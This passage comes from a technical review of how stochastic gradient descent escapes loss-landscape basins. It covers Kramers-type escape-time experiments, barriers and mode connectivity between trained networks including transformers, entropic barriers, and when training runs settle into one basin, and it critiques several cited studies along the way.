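Xie and colleagues began with the ten-dimensional Styblinski–Tang function, a standard test problem for optimizers, which has two valleys separated by a hump in each dimension. Runs started near the bottom of the deeper valley in every dimension and counted as escaped once any parameter passed the hump. Random shifts of the function served as training examples. With 100 escapes at each setting, the mean escape time was accurate to about 20%. The logarithm of the escape time rose linearly with the batch size, the inverse of the learning rate and the inverse of the curvature, as expected from their formula, with correlations above 0.99.

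They then trained networks with ten hidden units on four small datasets and found the same three straight lines, for escapes that took 50 to 100,000 steps. Because the locations of these networks' saddles are unknown, they counted a run as escaped when any parameter had moved more than 0.05 from its starting value.

A parabola with no second basin would also pass this test. When the noise is proportional to the curvature, a run spreads around the minimum with variance $\eta/2B$ in every direction. The time to reach a distance $a$ then grows roughly as $e^{a^2B/\eta}$, which already accounts for the lines in batch size and learning rate. To raise the curvature by a factor $k$, Xie and colleagues shrank the landscape and the box together, which divides $a^2$ by $k$ and produces the third line. The network results therefore support their model of the noise inside a basin but do not test saddle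 crossing. The test function does have a barrier, but they did not vary its height separately.

Mori and colleagues tested their power law on a network with ten hidden units that classified 10,000 images of handwritten digits as even or odd. They trained it until the loss levelled off at about 0.035, switched to batches of 10, and recorded how long the loss took to exceed a chosen multiple of its starting value. The mean time over 100 runs grew as a power of that multiple. The predicted exponent is $B/(\eta h)+1-n/2$. They set the curvature $h$ to 95.6, the largest value they found. They could only estimate the number $n$ of steep directions as roughly 10, and chose 9 because it fitted the results.

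That choice makes little difference. At a learning rate of 0.01, for example, the power is 7.0 with $n=9$ and 6.5 with $n=10$. The larger problem is that a run can exceed a loss threshold by climbing any wall of its basin, without coming near a pass. Mori and colleagues used the threshold because they could not tell when a run crossed a barrier. They also found the predicted power in linear regression, where the loss is a single parabola and has no barrier.

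### A network that lost a feature

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, used a model whose saddle can be calculated. The model is a linear network with three weight matrices and 170 parameters. It is trained on 512 random examples in which two features predict the output, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.8, and its loss includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ on the squared weights. The network has rank 2 when it uses both features and rank 1 when it uses only the stronger one.

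Let $\sigma$ be the strength with which the network uses the weaker feature. This feature contributes

$$\tfrac12(\sigma-0.8)^2+\tfrac{3\beta}{2}\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

to the loss. The penalty term rises so steeply from zero that ignoring the feature is always a local minimum. If $\beta$ is below a critical value, which they measured as 0.36, there is a second minimum where the network uses the feature, and a barrier lies between the two.

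Ersoy and Wiesner trained networks at $\beta=0.361$ until the networks lost the weaker feature, then lowered $\beta$ to 0.32 and continued training at a learning rate of 0.08 with batches of 64. The trapped networks took about 5,500 epochs, or 44,000 steps, to regain the feature. Networks that started from random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. Networks that had lost both features needed more than 7,000 epochs to regain one and more than 10,000 to regain both.

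They also timed the escape from rank 1 at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in $B/\eta$ ($R^2 = 0.991$), as Kramers' formula predicts. The slope gives a barrier height of $0.15\pm0.05$, about fifty times the 0.003 that they calculated from the loss.

### Why the fitted barrier is too high

Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the curvature of the saddle in 170 dimensions, but curvature cannot explain it. The curvatures enter the Eyring–Kramers law only through the prefactor, which does not contain the noise strength, so they shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Ersoy and Wiesner define an "effective barrier" by multiplying the logarithm of the prefactor by the noise strength, but the formula then divides that barrier by the noise strength, which cancels. The correction also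 has the wrong sign, because they describe the saddle as broader than the basin, and a broad saddle makes escape faster.

Part of the gap comes from an arithmetic error. At $\beta=0.32$, the paper's formula gives a saddle at $\sigma\approx0.09$ rather than the reported 0.41, which raises the barrier from 0.003 to 0.028. With this correction, the fitted barrier is about five times too high instead of fifty.

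An overestimate of the noise could account for a factor of five. A fit to escape times gives only the ratio of barrier to noise strength, so a noise strength that is five times too large yields a barrier that is five times too high. Ersoy and Wiesner scaled their noise strength by the trace of the gradient covariance, which adds up the noise in all 170 directions. Escape depends on the noise along the escape route, which is likely to be much weaker. The network passes the weaker feature through three weights in a row, each of size $w$, with $\sigma=w^3$. The gradient on each weight contains the product of the other two, so the noise in this direction is proportional to $w^2$ and its variance to $w^4$. When the network does not use the feature, $w$ is close to zero, so there is almost no noise in the one direction in which the network could escape.

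Another problem with the sweep is that Ersoy and Wiesner measure escape time in epochs, whereas Kramers' formula gives it in training time. Every epoch has the same number of steps, but the learning rate varies tenfold, so an epoch at 0.0005 covers a tenth of the training time of an epoch at 0.005. The conversion is therefore not constant within the sweep, although they argue that it is. A noise-free process that always took the same training time would need ten times as many epochs at the lowest rate as at the highest. Plotting it against $B/\eta$ at their five learning rates would give a linear fit with an $R^2$ of 0.91. Their $R^2$ of 0.991 is higher, but a high $R^2$ from five points is weaker evidence for barrier crossing than it looks.

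The 5,500 epochs at a learning rate of 0.08, or 3,520 units of training time, also do not fit the sweep. At a learning rate of 0.005 the noise is 16 times weaker, so escape should take at least 3,520 units, which is 88,000 epochs at that rate. At 0.0005 it should take at least 880,000 epochs. These lower bounds ignore the growth of the exponent as the noise weakens. With the curvatures of this minimum and saddle, the one-parameter formula has a prefactor of about 25 units, so an escape in 3,520 units implies an exponent of about 5. At 0.005 the exponent would be 16 times larger, about 79, and the wait would exceed $10^{35}$ units. If runs escaped at every rate in the sweep, either the long delay at 0.08 has another cause or the two experiments differed in a way the paper does not describe.

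### Escape in the forbidden direction

Under the same loss formula, the trapped networks moved to a minimum with higher loss. The two minima have equal loss at $\beta\approx0.295$. At $\beta=0.32$, the rank-1 network, which ignores the weaker feature, has the lower loss by about 0.02, although Ersoy and Wiesner call rank 2 the global minimum. Using the measured critical value of 0.36 instead of the theoretical 0.351 raises the point of equal loss only to 0.302. The barrier to returning is just 0.009. At the noise level implied by a 5,500-epoch escape, a network should therefore return to rank 1 within about 200 epochs, but Ersoy and Wiesner describe no returns.

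Ersoy and Wiesner's work has a more basic conflict with a theorem of Wang and Jacot, by which SGD in networks of this type can move to a lower rank but never return to a higher one. Wang and Jacot proved the theorem for matrix completion and expect the part that rules out a return to hold for other squared-error losses. Ersoy and Wiesner list the paper in their references but do not discuss it.

The reasoning behind the theorem also applies to their network. The penalty's pull on a small weight, $\beta w$, is stronger than the data's pull, which is about $w^2$ times the correlation in the minibatch. Even in a batch of the 64 most favourable of the 512 examples, the average product of input and output would be below 4. With $\beta=0.32$, every possible batch therefore shrinks a weight below 0.08, whereas the saddle is at $w\approx0.45$. The weights of a trapped network would decay to the size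 of rounding errors within about a hundred epochs, and minibatch noise could not bring them back. The theorem assumes a small penalty and a small learning rate, but a larger penalty strengthens the pull toward zero, and the sweep used very small learning rates.

The escapes may have happened at a different penalty, because the caption of the figure that shows them gives $\beta=0.03$ instead of 0.32. At 0.03 the saddle is at $w\approx0.04$ and the barrier is only about $2\times10^{-5}$. A network that had kept slightly larger weights for the weaker feature would then regain it by plain gradient descent, after a delay that depended on how small those weights were. Training some of the trapped networks on full batches would show whether noise causes the escapes, since networks that need noise to escape should then stay trapped forever. Ersoy and Wiesner report no such control at this setting.

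Wang and Jacot timed jumps in the permitted direction, from higher to lower rank. They trained networks to fill in a 2×2 matrix with one missing entry, which must be 4 for the matrix to have rank 1. A three-layer network trained with a large penalty and a learning rate of 0.2 fell from rank 2 to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. When they continued training from various points in this run with a small penalty and a small learning rate, the network filled in the missing entry correctly only from points after the jump. On a harder matrix, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, whereas all five four-layer networks did.

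*Stochastic Collapse* (2023) describes the same attraction in more general terms. Once an SGD run is inside certain sets of parameters, such as those in which a group of units is switched off, it stays there whatever minibatches it draws. Gradient noise can pull nearby runs into such a set.

### Grokking

The title of Ersoy and Wiesner's paper attributes grokking to noise-driven escape. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs badly on new data for a long time before abruptly improving. Power and colleagues discovered it in 2022 in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. If the delay were the time needed to cross a barrier, grokking would be a rare case where researchers could observe basin escape in ordinary training.

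The trapped networks show a long delay and a sudden improvement, but they never fit their training data during the delay. To reproduce the gap between training and test error, Ersoy and Wiesner trained on only 25 examples with a penalty of $\beta=0.0025$. Test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. But the batch size was 64, so unless the code drew examples with repeats, every batch was the whole training set and there was no minibatch noise. The barrier at this penalty is also tiny, around $10^{-8}$. Noiseless gradient descent adequately explains the delay. If the weights for the weaker feature start at 0.01, they take about 1,400 steps to reach the size at which Ersoy and Wiesner count an escape.

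Other evidence suggests that grokking does not need noise. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Gromov, who observed grokking under full-batch gradient descent. The same paper reports that the order of the training data can create or remove the delay before generalization. In one order, a network began to generalize in the first epoch, but in random order it memorized the data and had not generalized after 5,000 epochs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) derives sufficient conditions for grokking in gradient descent with weight decay, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives the delay in a simple model from the initialization, signal strength, regularization and amount of data.

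Some theories explain grokking through noise without a barrier in the loss. *How to explain grokking* (2024) treats it as a random walk among parameter settings that all have zero training loss, from a narrow region into a wide one. A random walk takes time proportional to the square of the distance, which would fit a memorization phase of about a thousand steps followed by a delay of about a million. However, minibatch noise vanishes at exactly zero loss, so the walk needs another source of randomness or a loss slightly above zero. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) also derives the time of the transition from a stochastic equation, for training with weight decay.

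Zhang and colleagues compare grokking to the slow relaxation of glass. According to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), they found that between memorization and generalization the training loss falls steadily and the number of accessible states does not collapse, so neither the loss nor the entropy presents a barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner allow that "grokking" may refer to several different phenomena. Barrier crossing could still cause some of them, but their experiments do not identify such a case.

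### Stalling at flat points

A minimum is degenerate if the loss has zero curvature there in at least one direction. Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, simulated models with one or two parameters to see how SGD behaves near degenerate minima.

In one model the loss was $(w+w_0)^2(w-w_0)^4$, which has an ordinary minimum at $-w_0$ and a degenerate one at $w_0$. In 10,000 simulations with $w_0=1.8$, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20, almost every run that started near the ordinary minimum crossed to the degenerate one within 500 steps. The number remaining fell exponentially, as it does in a Kramers escape. But the escape rate depended mainly on the learning rate and the curvature, and only slightly on the batch size. Raising $w_0$ from 1.6 to 1.8 doubled the barrier and sharpened the minimum, and the runs escaped sooner.

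These results look more like linear instability than barrier crossing. Linear instability sets in when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. In this simulation, the paper's definition of the loss gives a product of 1.7, while its printed gradient formula gives 3.4, so the minimum was either close to the limit or well past it. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) gives a similar example with one parameter and no minibatch noise, in which gradient descent settles in a sharp minimum at a small learning rate and leaves it for a broader one at a larger rate.

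When both minima were degenerate, Corlouer and Macé saw no escapes, even with momentum. Near such minima, the noise fades along with the curvature. Runs can also get stuck where there is no barrier. In a two-parameter model, the loss was zero along a line with one point flatter than the rest. When the loss rose quadratically on either side of the line, noise kept pushing runs off it, and each time the gradient carried them a little closer to the flattest point. When the loss rose as the fourth power, the noise died out on the line, and runs stayed where they had landed for all 5,000 steps. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) proves that, in one dimension, SGD stays longer near a critical point the more derivatives of the loss vanish there.

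Bayesian theory predicts that, with enough data, probability concentrates at the flattest of several equally good minima, but the stalled runs did not reach it. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) models the late phase of training as diffusion through a porous material. It finds that the local steady state of SGD, if one exists, is close to a modified Bayesian distribution. Because this result is local, it is compatible with runs that never reach the flattest region.

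More noise does not always speed up escape. In the small network of *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning* (2020), noise pulls runs towards regions where units duplicate one another. The escape time is shortest at an intermediate noise level and increases beyond it. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) reports 120 training runs of small recurrent networks, 45 of which got past an initial plateau and learned a memory task. Its statistical fit implies that doubling the batch size roughly tripled the escape rate, whereas both Gaussian escape theories predict a slowdown. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) constructs landscapes in which escape can be made arbitrarily slow at every learning rate.

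### From small systems to large networks

The best evidence for an exponential law comes from the ten-dimensional test function, where the saddle is known and the noise acts in every direction. It supports putting batch size and learning rate in the exponent when a large network meets the same conditions. But a rank-1 network has no noise in the direction it would need to move to escape, and a fully degenerate minimum has almost no noise in any direction. Language models could have many features that they do not yet use, and for those the rank-1 network may be the better comparison.

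Even where the exponential form is right, predicting an escape time requires the barrier height and the noise strength along the escape route. In a network with 170 parameters and a loss that can be written on one line, the fitted barrier was still wrong by a factor of five. For a large network, an error of that size in the exponent could change the prediction from escape in a thousand steps to no escape at all. The experiments also favour short escapes, because researchers can only time those that finish. The slowest escape that Xie and colleagues recorded took 100,000 steps.

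None of these experiments measured repeated crossings in both directions between two basins. The loss gap affects where a run ends only if such crossings occur, so the long-run odds remain a prediction. Corlouer and Macé add that developers usually stop training large language models before they converge, at points that are more likely to be saddles than minima. From such a point, a model may still be able to reach a lower loss without crossing a barrier.

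## Barriers found between trained networks

The escape formulas require the height of a barrier as an input. Nobody can calculate this height for a large network, because the saddles are too hard to find. Researchers instead search for a path between two trained networks on which the loss stays low. If they find one, no loss barrier separates the two networks, but a failed search does not prove that a barrier exists, because it may have missed a path.

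### The straight-line barrier

The easiest path to check is the straight line. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the parameters of two trained networks with the same architecture. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, measure how far the loss on the line rises above a straight interpolation between the losses at its ends:

$$\mathcal{B} = \max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[L\big(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B\big)-\lambda L(\theta_A)-(1-\lambda)L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

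A trained, low-loss network is also called a mode. Mode connectivity means a continuous low-loss path joins two modes, and linear mode connectivity means the straight line between them is such a path.

The rise in loss along the straight line between two trained networks is only an upper limit on the barrier between them, because the loss may rise less along another path. If the loss stays flat along the line, there is no barrier.

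A network with two ReLU units and one input shows the difference. Its output is

$$f(x)=v_1\max(0,w_1x)+v_2\max(0,w_2x),$$

and it has to learn $f(1)=1$ and $f(-1)=1$. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. One solution has $w_1=1$, $w_2=-1$ and both output weights equal to 1, so the first unit handles the input 1 and the second handles −1. Swapping the units gives another solution that computes the same function. Halfway along the straight line between them, both input weights are zero, the output is zero for both inputs, and the loss is 1.

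A path with two bends has a lower barrier. It first lowers $w_1$ from 1 to 0, then lowers it to −1 while raising $w_2$ from −1 to 0, so that the two units together still give the right output at $x=-1$. Finally, it raises $w_2$ to 1. Only the output at $x=1$ is ever wrong, and the loss never exceeds 1/2. No path can have a lower barrier, because $w_1$ has to pass through zero, where the first unit outputs 0 for both inputs. The second unit responds to only one of them, so the network's output for the other is 0 instead of 1. The true barrier is therefore 1/2, half the barrier along the straight line.

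Adding a third unit removes the barrier. While the spare unit's output weight is zero, its input weight can move to 1 without affecting the output. The first unit's output weight can then shift gradually to the spare unit. Once the first unit's output weight reaches zero, its input weight can change to match the second unit's, and the second unit's output weight can shift to it. The second unit can then take over from the spare in the same way, which completes the swap. The function never changes, so the loss stays at zero. Wider networks have more spare units, and so more ways around a barrier.

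### Curved paths of low loss

In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. reported curved low-loss paths between independently trained image classifiers. Garipov's group fitted a simple curve between two networks. Draxler's method, AutoNEB, places a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between the two, links them by imaginary springs, and trains each one to lower its loss without sliding along the chain. It inserts another network wherever the loss between two neighbours is still high.

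These results helped to change the common picture of the landscape from isolated basins to one connected valley, but part of the evidence was weaker than it looked. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, found that the training script released by Garipov's group uses the same random seed by default. Two runs of it start from identical weights and end close together. When Tian and colleagues used the method on two networks with different seeds, the training loss along the curve exceeded 1.15. Four runs of AutoNEB gave peaks between 0.5 and 1.5, although Draxler and colleagues had reported about 0.03. (An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on this task.)

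Tian and colleagues' method moves one network towards the other in small steps, a few layers at a time. After each step it rescales the weights to their original variance and retrains briefly until the loss is low again. The training loss stayed below 0.1 for at least ten pairs of networks in each of three architectures. With more computation, they kept it below 0.006 along a path between two residual networks. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) used a similar method in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* to connect one pair of image generators and one pair of small models that match images to text.

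The raw barriers between independently trained networks therefore seem to be avoidable in many architectures. But SGD may not be able to find the paths that a directed search can. For the residual networks, the search took the equivalent of at least 3,584 passes through the data, whereas training each network took 30. Every step of the search also used the location of the destination, which SGD does not have.

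### Aligning two networks

Much of the straight-line barrier between independently trained networks comes from the arbitrary order of their units, as in the two-unit example. A layer of 512 units can be ordered in about $10^{1166}$ ways, and the network computes the same function in each case if the units keep their connections. In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that SGD solutions all lie in a single basin once their units are suitably reordered.

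Weight matching reorders one network's units so that their incoming and outgoing weights resemble the other network's as closely as possible. According to Theus and colleagues, aligning units this way and then refining the order by training removed the straight-line barrier between certain modified residual networks. Reordering was not enough for transformers, whose weights can change in more ways without changing the network's function.

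Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text, has one such freedom. Its scores depend on two matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, only through the product $W_QW_K^{\top}$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(W_QM)\,(W_KM^{-\top})^{\top}=W_QW_K^{\top},$$

so replacing the pair by $W_QM$ and $W_KM^{-\top}$ changes nothing. A second freedom concerns the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Rotating it has no effect if all the matrices that read from it or write to it rotate as well, provided that the normalisation steps only rescale the vector's length. (Other common kinds of normalisation can be rewritten in this form.) Each function therefore has continuous families of copies as well as reordered ones.

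Theus and colleagues start from weight matching, then adjust the alignment by gradient descent to lower the loss near the middle of the line between the two networks. For small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 1.69 without alignment, 0.36 after weight matching, and zero with the full learned alignment. When they restricted the learned alignment of the residual stream to reordering, the barrier was 0.45.

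An aligned path ends at a copy of the second network rather than the network itself. The copy computes the same function, so the distinction does not matter for questions about behaviour. The aligned barrier is therefore an upper bound on the lowest barrier along any path between the two functions.

### Measurements on transformers

In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) extended alignment to much larger models by transforming both networks instead of one. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters on five text collections and added one trainable bend to the aligned path.

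| Networks | Straight line, not aligned | Straight line, aligned | Aligned, one bend | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | 4.35 | 0.41 | – | Theus and colleagues |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6.28 | 0.18 | – | Li and Shen |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 | – | Li and Shen |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 | – | Li and Shen |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 | – | Li and Shen |
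| GPT-2 trained with AdamW | – | 0.26–0.45 | 0.04–0.06 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-2 trained with Muon | – | 0.18–0.43 | 0.01–0.06 | Zhang and colleagues |

A barrier of 0.18 means that, at the worst point on the path, the typical probability of the correct next word is about 16% lower than at the ends. Before alignment, the same path between the two large Pythia models passed through almost useless networks. Alignment therefore removes most of the apparent barrier, although the OLMo result shows that size alone does not guarantee this.

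These figures are low by the standards of model merging, the practice of averaging trained networks, but not obviously low compared with minibatch noise. In the earlier example with a noise strength of 0.001, a million-step run could cross a barrier of only about 0.01, so a barrier of 0.05 would have trapped it. An upper limit of 0.05 therefore does not show that SGD could cross, although the noise strength in these models may be quite different and a path with a lower barrier may exist.

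The figures for the largest models probably also understate the climb along the measured path. Li and Shen adjusted the alignment and measured the barrier on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, whereas the Pythia models had been trained on a much broader collection. Adjusting the alignment can fit the points between the ends of the path to WikiText, while the ends themselves compute fixed functions. For the 6.9-billion-parameter pair, the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) is about 13 at both ends, falls to 9.7 a tenth of the way along, and rises to 15.7 in the middle. The loss therefore climbs by 0.48 between the lowest and highest of these points, although the reported barrier is 0.18. Escape depends on the loss on the original training data, which Li and Shen did not report.

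The interpolated models were also less capable than the originals, despite their low loss on WikiText. On one set of science questions, the original billion-parameter Pythia model answered 84% correctly and the matched interpolated model answered 64%. On a second set, the score fell from 57% to 37%. Li and Shen suggest that a longer alignment on more data might reduce the damage.

### A barrier that depends on the optimizer

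AdamW is the version of Adam most often used for language models. Muon is a newer optimizer that evens out the size of each update across the directions of a weight matrix. Zhang and colleagues found that a few directions are much stronger than the rest in weight matrices trained with AdamW, while Muon spreads the strength more evenly. Along a path between an AdamW model and a Muon model, the weights changed smoothly from one pattern to the other, and the validation loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 at the points they show.

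They also proved two results about networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, limits the size of each weight under AdamW and how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector under Muon. If the network is wide enough, all the perfect solutions within one optimizer's limit form a connected set. With only two hidden units, the AdamW solutions can be disconnected from the Muon solutions, and any path between the two groups then reaches a loss of at least 1/2.

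The cause is the same as in the two-unit example above. The inputs come in opposite pairs, and each unit can respond to only one member of a pair. Several pairs can be divided between the units in different ways, so the pieces contain different functions as well as reordered copies. Changing the division forces a unit to respond to neither input in some pair. Both optimizers reach zero loss in this construction, so the limits on the weights determine which side of the barrier the solution lies on.

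### Flat saddles without bad valleys

In other networks, no barrier separates a poor solution from a better one. Furman and colleagues prove this for tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in stages along the branches of a tree. From any parameter setting with a loss above zero, a continuous path leads to a lower loss, and the loss never rises along the way. The theorem requires that the network be able to represent the target exactly, and it concerns the squared error averaged over all possible inputs. The team checked its two main theorems with the proof assistant Lean.

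Local minima can still exist in these networks. In one example from the paper, unused weights prevent every small step from lowering the loss. Shrinking those weights doesn't change the loss, since they don't affect the output, and afterward small steps can lower it. No local minimum with a loss above zero remains once the weights are as small as they can be while still computing the same function.

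This does not make learning easy. Furman and colleagues consider parity, the task of deciding whether an even or odd number of $n$ inputs are switched on, and a saddle at which every weight is 1/2. Within a short distance $r$ of it, the loss can fall by at most

$$C\,r^{\,n/2+1}$$

for some constant $C$. With 32 inputs and $r=0.1$, that is $C\times10^{-17}$. The quick departure from saddles that Hu and colleagues proved requires a direction in which the loss curves downwards, and this saddle has none. A run could therefore stall for a very long time on almost level ground with no barrier in front of it.

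The theorem also doesn't cover paths between two perfect solutions, because it guarantees a path to a lower loss, and their loss is already as low as possible.

### Entropic barriers

Low-loss paths can join independently trained networks, yet SGD does not drift along them. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) proposes that this is because the valley narrows between the solutions and noise pushes training runs back towards the wider parts.

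Take a valley with position $y$ along its floor and displacement $x$ across it:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\,g(y)\,x^2 .$$

The loss is zero everywhere on the floor, but the curvature $g(y)$ of the walls varies. Suppose the noise has the same strength $D$ in both directions and that $x$ settles much faster than $y$ moves. At each position $y$, the displacement then fluctuates with variance $D/g(y)$. The slope of the loss along the valley is $\tfrac12g'(y)x^2$, which averages $\tfrac12D\,g'(y)/g(y)$ over these fluctuations. On average, the run therefore moves along the valley as if the floor had the height

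$$V_{\text{eff}}(y)=\frac D2\,\ln g(y).$$

Di Carlo and colleagues give $D\ln g(y)$, with their temperature $T$ written here as $D$. Their derivation drops the factor of 1/2 that comes from the loss, so for one steep direction their result is twice the correct value. For two equally steep directions, the correct total is $D\ln g(y)$. With many steep directions, the contributions add up to $D/2$ times the logarithm of the product of the curvatures. The same effect produces the square root of the Hessian determinants in the long-run odds between two basins.

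If the curvature in each of 20 steep directions doubles between the ends of a path and its middle, the effective height rises by $10D\ln2$, or $6.9D$, although the loss itself never rises. In the long run, training spends about a thousand times less time on a stretch in the middle than on an equally long stretch near the ends. This factor does not depend on $D$, because the effective barrier grows in proportion to the noise. Stronger noise makes an ordinary loss barrier exponentially easier to cross, but only speeds up motion along a narrowing valley.

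Noise whose variance is proportional to the curvature should confine the run even more. The variance of $x$ is then $\eta/2B$ everywhere, and repeating the calculation gives an effective height of $\eta\,g(y)/4B$, which grows linearly with the curvature rather than logarithmically. Almost no noise acts along the flat floor to carry the run past the narrow part. With either kind of noise, the effect disappears if the network fits every example perfectly, because the minibatch noise then vanishes.

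To look for entropic barriers, Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and connected them with AutoNEB. The loss along the paths was often lower than at the ends, a better result than Tian and colleagues obtained from AutoNEB on a narrower network. The curvature rose steeply towards the middle of the paths, as measured by both the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and an estimate of the sum of all its eigenvalues. For one path, the whole estimated spectrum shifted upwards. The curvature kept increasing after the loss had levelled off, so the rise was not just a side effect of the lower loss.

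They then started networks at points along one path and trained them with a modified SGD that moved the parameters back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, even where the loss rose in that direction, and those that started farther from it took longer. The drift was faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as expected if noise causes it. Adam and SGD with momentum produced a stronger drift than plain SGD.

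Di Carlo and colleagues report that, without the modification, SGD left the path. The drift therefore shows that a force acts along the path, but not that this force would keep an unconstrained run near its starting solution. The noise was also much stronger than it is late in training. The drift runs used a learning rate of 0.02 with batches of 16, whereas the original training ended at 0.00016 with batches of 256. After adjusting for the momentum in the original training, the ratio of learning rate to batch size was about 200 times higher in the drift runs. At the end of training, both the force and the random motion it opposes would be weaker by a similar factor.

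Like the straight-line barrier, an entropic barrier measured on one path is only an upper limit. AutoNEB searches for low loss, not low curvature, so a flatter route might exist, a bias that Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge. They found similar bumps in curvature on straight lines between networks that had shared the first part of their training. As the shared part got longer, these bumps outlasted the loss barriers.

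### Whether different behaviours lie in different basins

Two networks can perform equally well on the training task and still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. If a loss barrier separates them, a training run that reaches one may never reach the other.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied loss barriers between copies of the language model BERT trained on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The copies fell into clusters. Test loss stayed low along straight lines between copies in the same cluster, but lines between clusters crossed a barrier. On test sentences designed to reveal how the copies made their decisions, one cluster behaved as if it ignored word order, and another relied on rules of thumb about syntax.

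All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, so differences in the order of their units are unlikely to have caused these barriers. But the barriers lie on straight lines between the networks, and a curved path might avoid them. The clusters are good evidence that a network's position in weight space predicts how it generalises, but weaker evidence that SGD could not move between the strategies.

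Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied image classifiers that rely on spurious cues, which are features such as the background that predict the right answer in the training images but are not part of the object. They argue that two networks rely on different features if they are not linearly connected, even after alignment. Fine-tuning on new data could leave a network's reliance on a spurious cue intact. They also found curved low-loss paths between networks that relied on different cues, so networks can behave differently without a barrier on every path between them.

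Work from 2026 also suggests that behaviour can change along a path of low loss. Tian and colleagues found a path between two residual networks on which the training loss stayed low but the test loss rose. Zhang and colleagues connected AdamW and Muon models trained on one text collection and tested the intermediate models on another. The intermediate models did better on the unfamiliar text than expected from the losses at the two ends, and the path had only a small barrier on the original text.

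A small model shows how two behaviours can be separated without any barrier in how well they fit the data. Suppose a network predicts

$$a_1a_2a_3\,x_1+b_1b_2b_3\,x_2,$$

and that the cues $x_1$ and $x_2$ always agree with each other and with the correct answer during training. The fit is perfect whenever the two products add up to one. A path of perfect fits therefore leads from complete reliance on the first cue to complete reliance on the second, although the two extremes behave differently as soon as the cues disagree.

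Now add a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. If the first cue carries a share $s$ of the prediction, the smallest possible sum is

$$3s^{2/3}+3(1-s)^{2/3} .$$

This is 3 when the network uses one cue and about 3.78 when it uses both equally, so the penalty alone creates a barrier of about $0.78\lambda$. With a weight decay of 0.0005, as in the Wide ResNet experiments, $\lambda$ is 0.00025 and the barrier is only 0.0002. That is a fifth of the noise strength in the earlier example, but a run that relies only on the first cue still cannot cross the barrier, however low it is, because the noise does not act on the unused weights, as in Ersoy and Wiesner's rank-1 networks.

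## When a training run settles into one basin

A barrier between two trained networks affects training only if a run meets it while the noise is still strong enough to push the run over it. Researchers cannot tell from the finished networks when a run met the barrier, so they have followed single runs step by step and have copied runs partway through training to see where the copies end up.

### Looking for crossings along the path

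Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *A Walk with SGD*, trained image classifiers with plain SGD. For each step, they computed the loss on the full training set at ten points between the old parameters and the new ones. They counted a crossing whenever any of these points had a higher loss than both ends. Their two larger networks made no crossings in epochs 1 and 10, which had 450 steps each. The two networks made 5 and 2 crossings respectively in epoch 25, and 13 and 23 in epoch 100. Most steps went from one wall of a valley to the other, with lower loss in between.

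This test would miss most slow escapes. Suppose a step near a saddle moves a distance $a$ in the escape direction, where the curvature is $-c$, and a distance $b$ sideways, where the curvature is $h$. The loss along the step then bends upwards if $hb^2$ is greater than $ca^2$. A large network has many steep sideways directions, so the sideways motion usually dominates, and even a step at the saddle looks like a jump between valley walls. The low counts are therefore only weak evidence against gradual climbs, though they are good evidence against leaps over high, narrow barriers.

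Xing and colleagues also found that the lowest loss along each step, which they call the valley floor, rose and fell from one step to the next. The run stayed above this floor, and by more at larger learning rates. In the first epoch, its average height above the floor was 0.0625 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0102 at 0.05. They conclude that a large learning rate carries SGD over barriers on the floor. But an uneven floor is not clear evidence of barriers, because the lowest loss along a step would also fluctuate in a simple bowl as noise shifted the run in all the other steep directions.

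One of their experiments does suggest that minibatch noise can free a stuck run. They trained a network with full gradients plus noise of equal strength in every direction until the loss stopped falling. Lowering the learning rate or removing the noise did not help, but switching to SGD lowered the loss again. However, the network may have been in a nearly flat region of the loss surface rather than in a basin.

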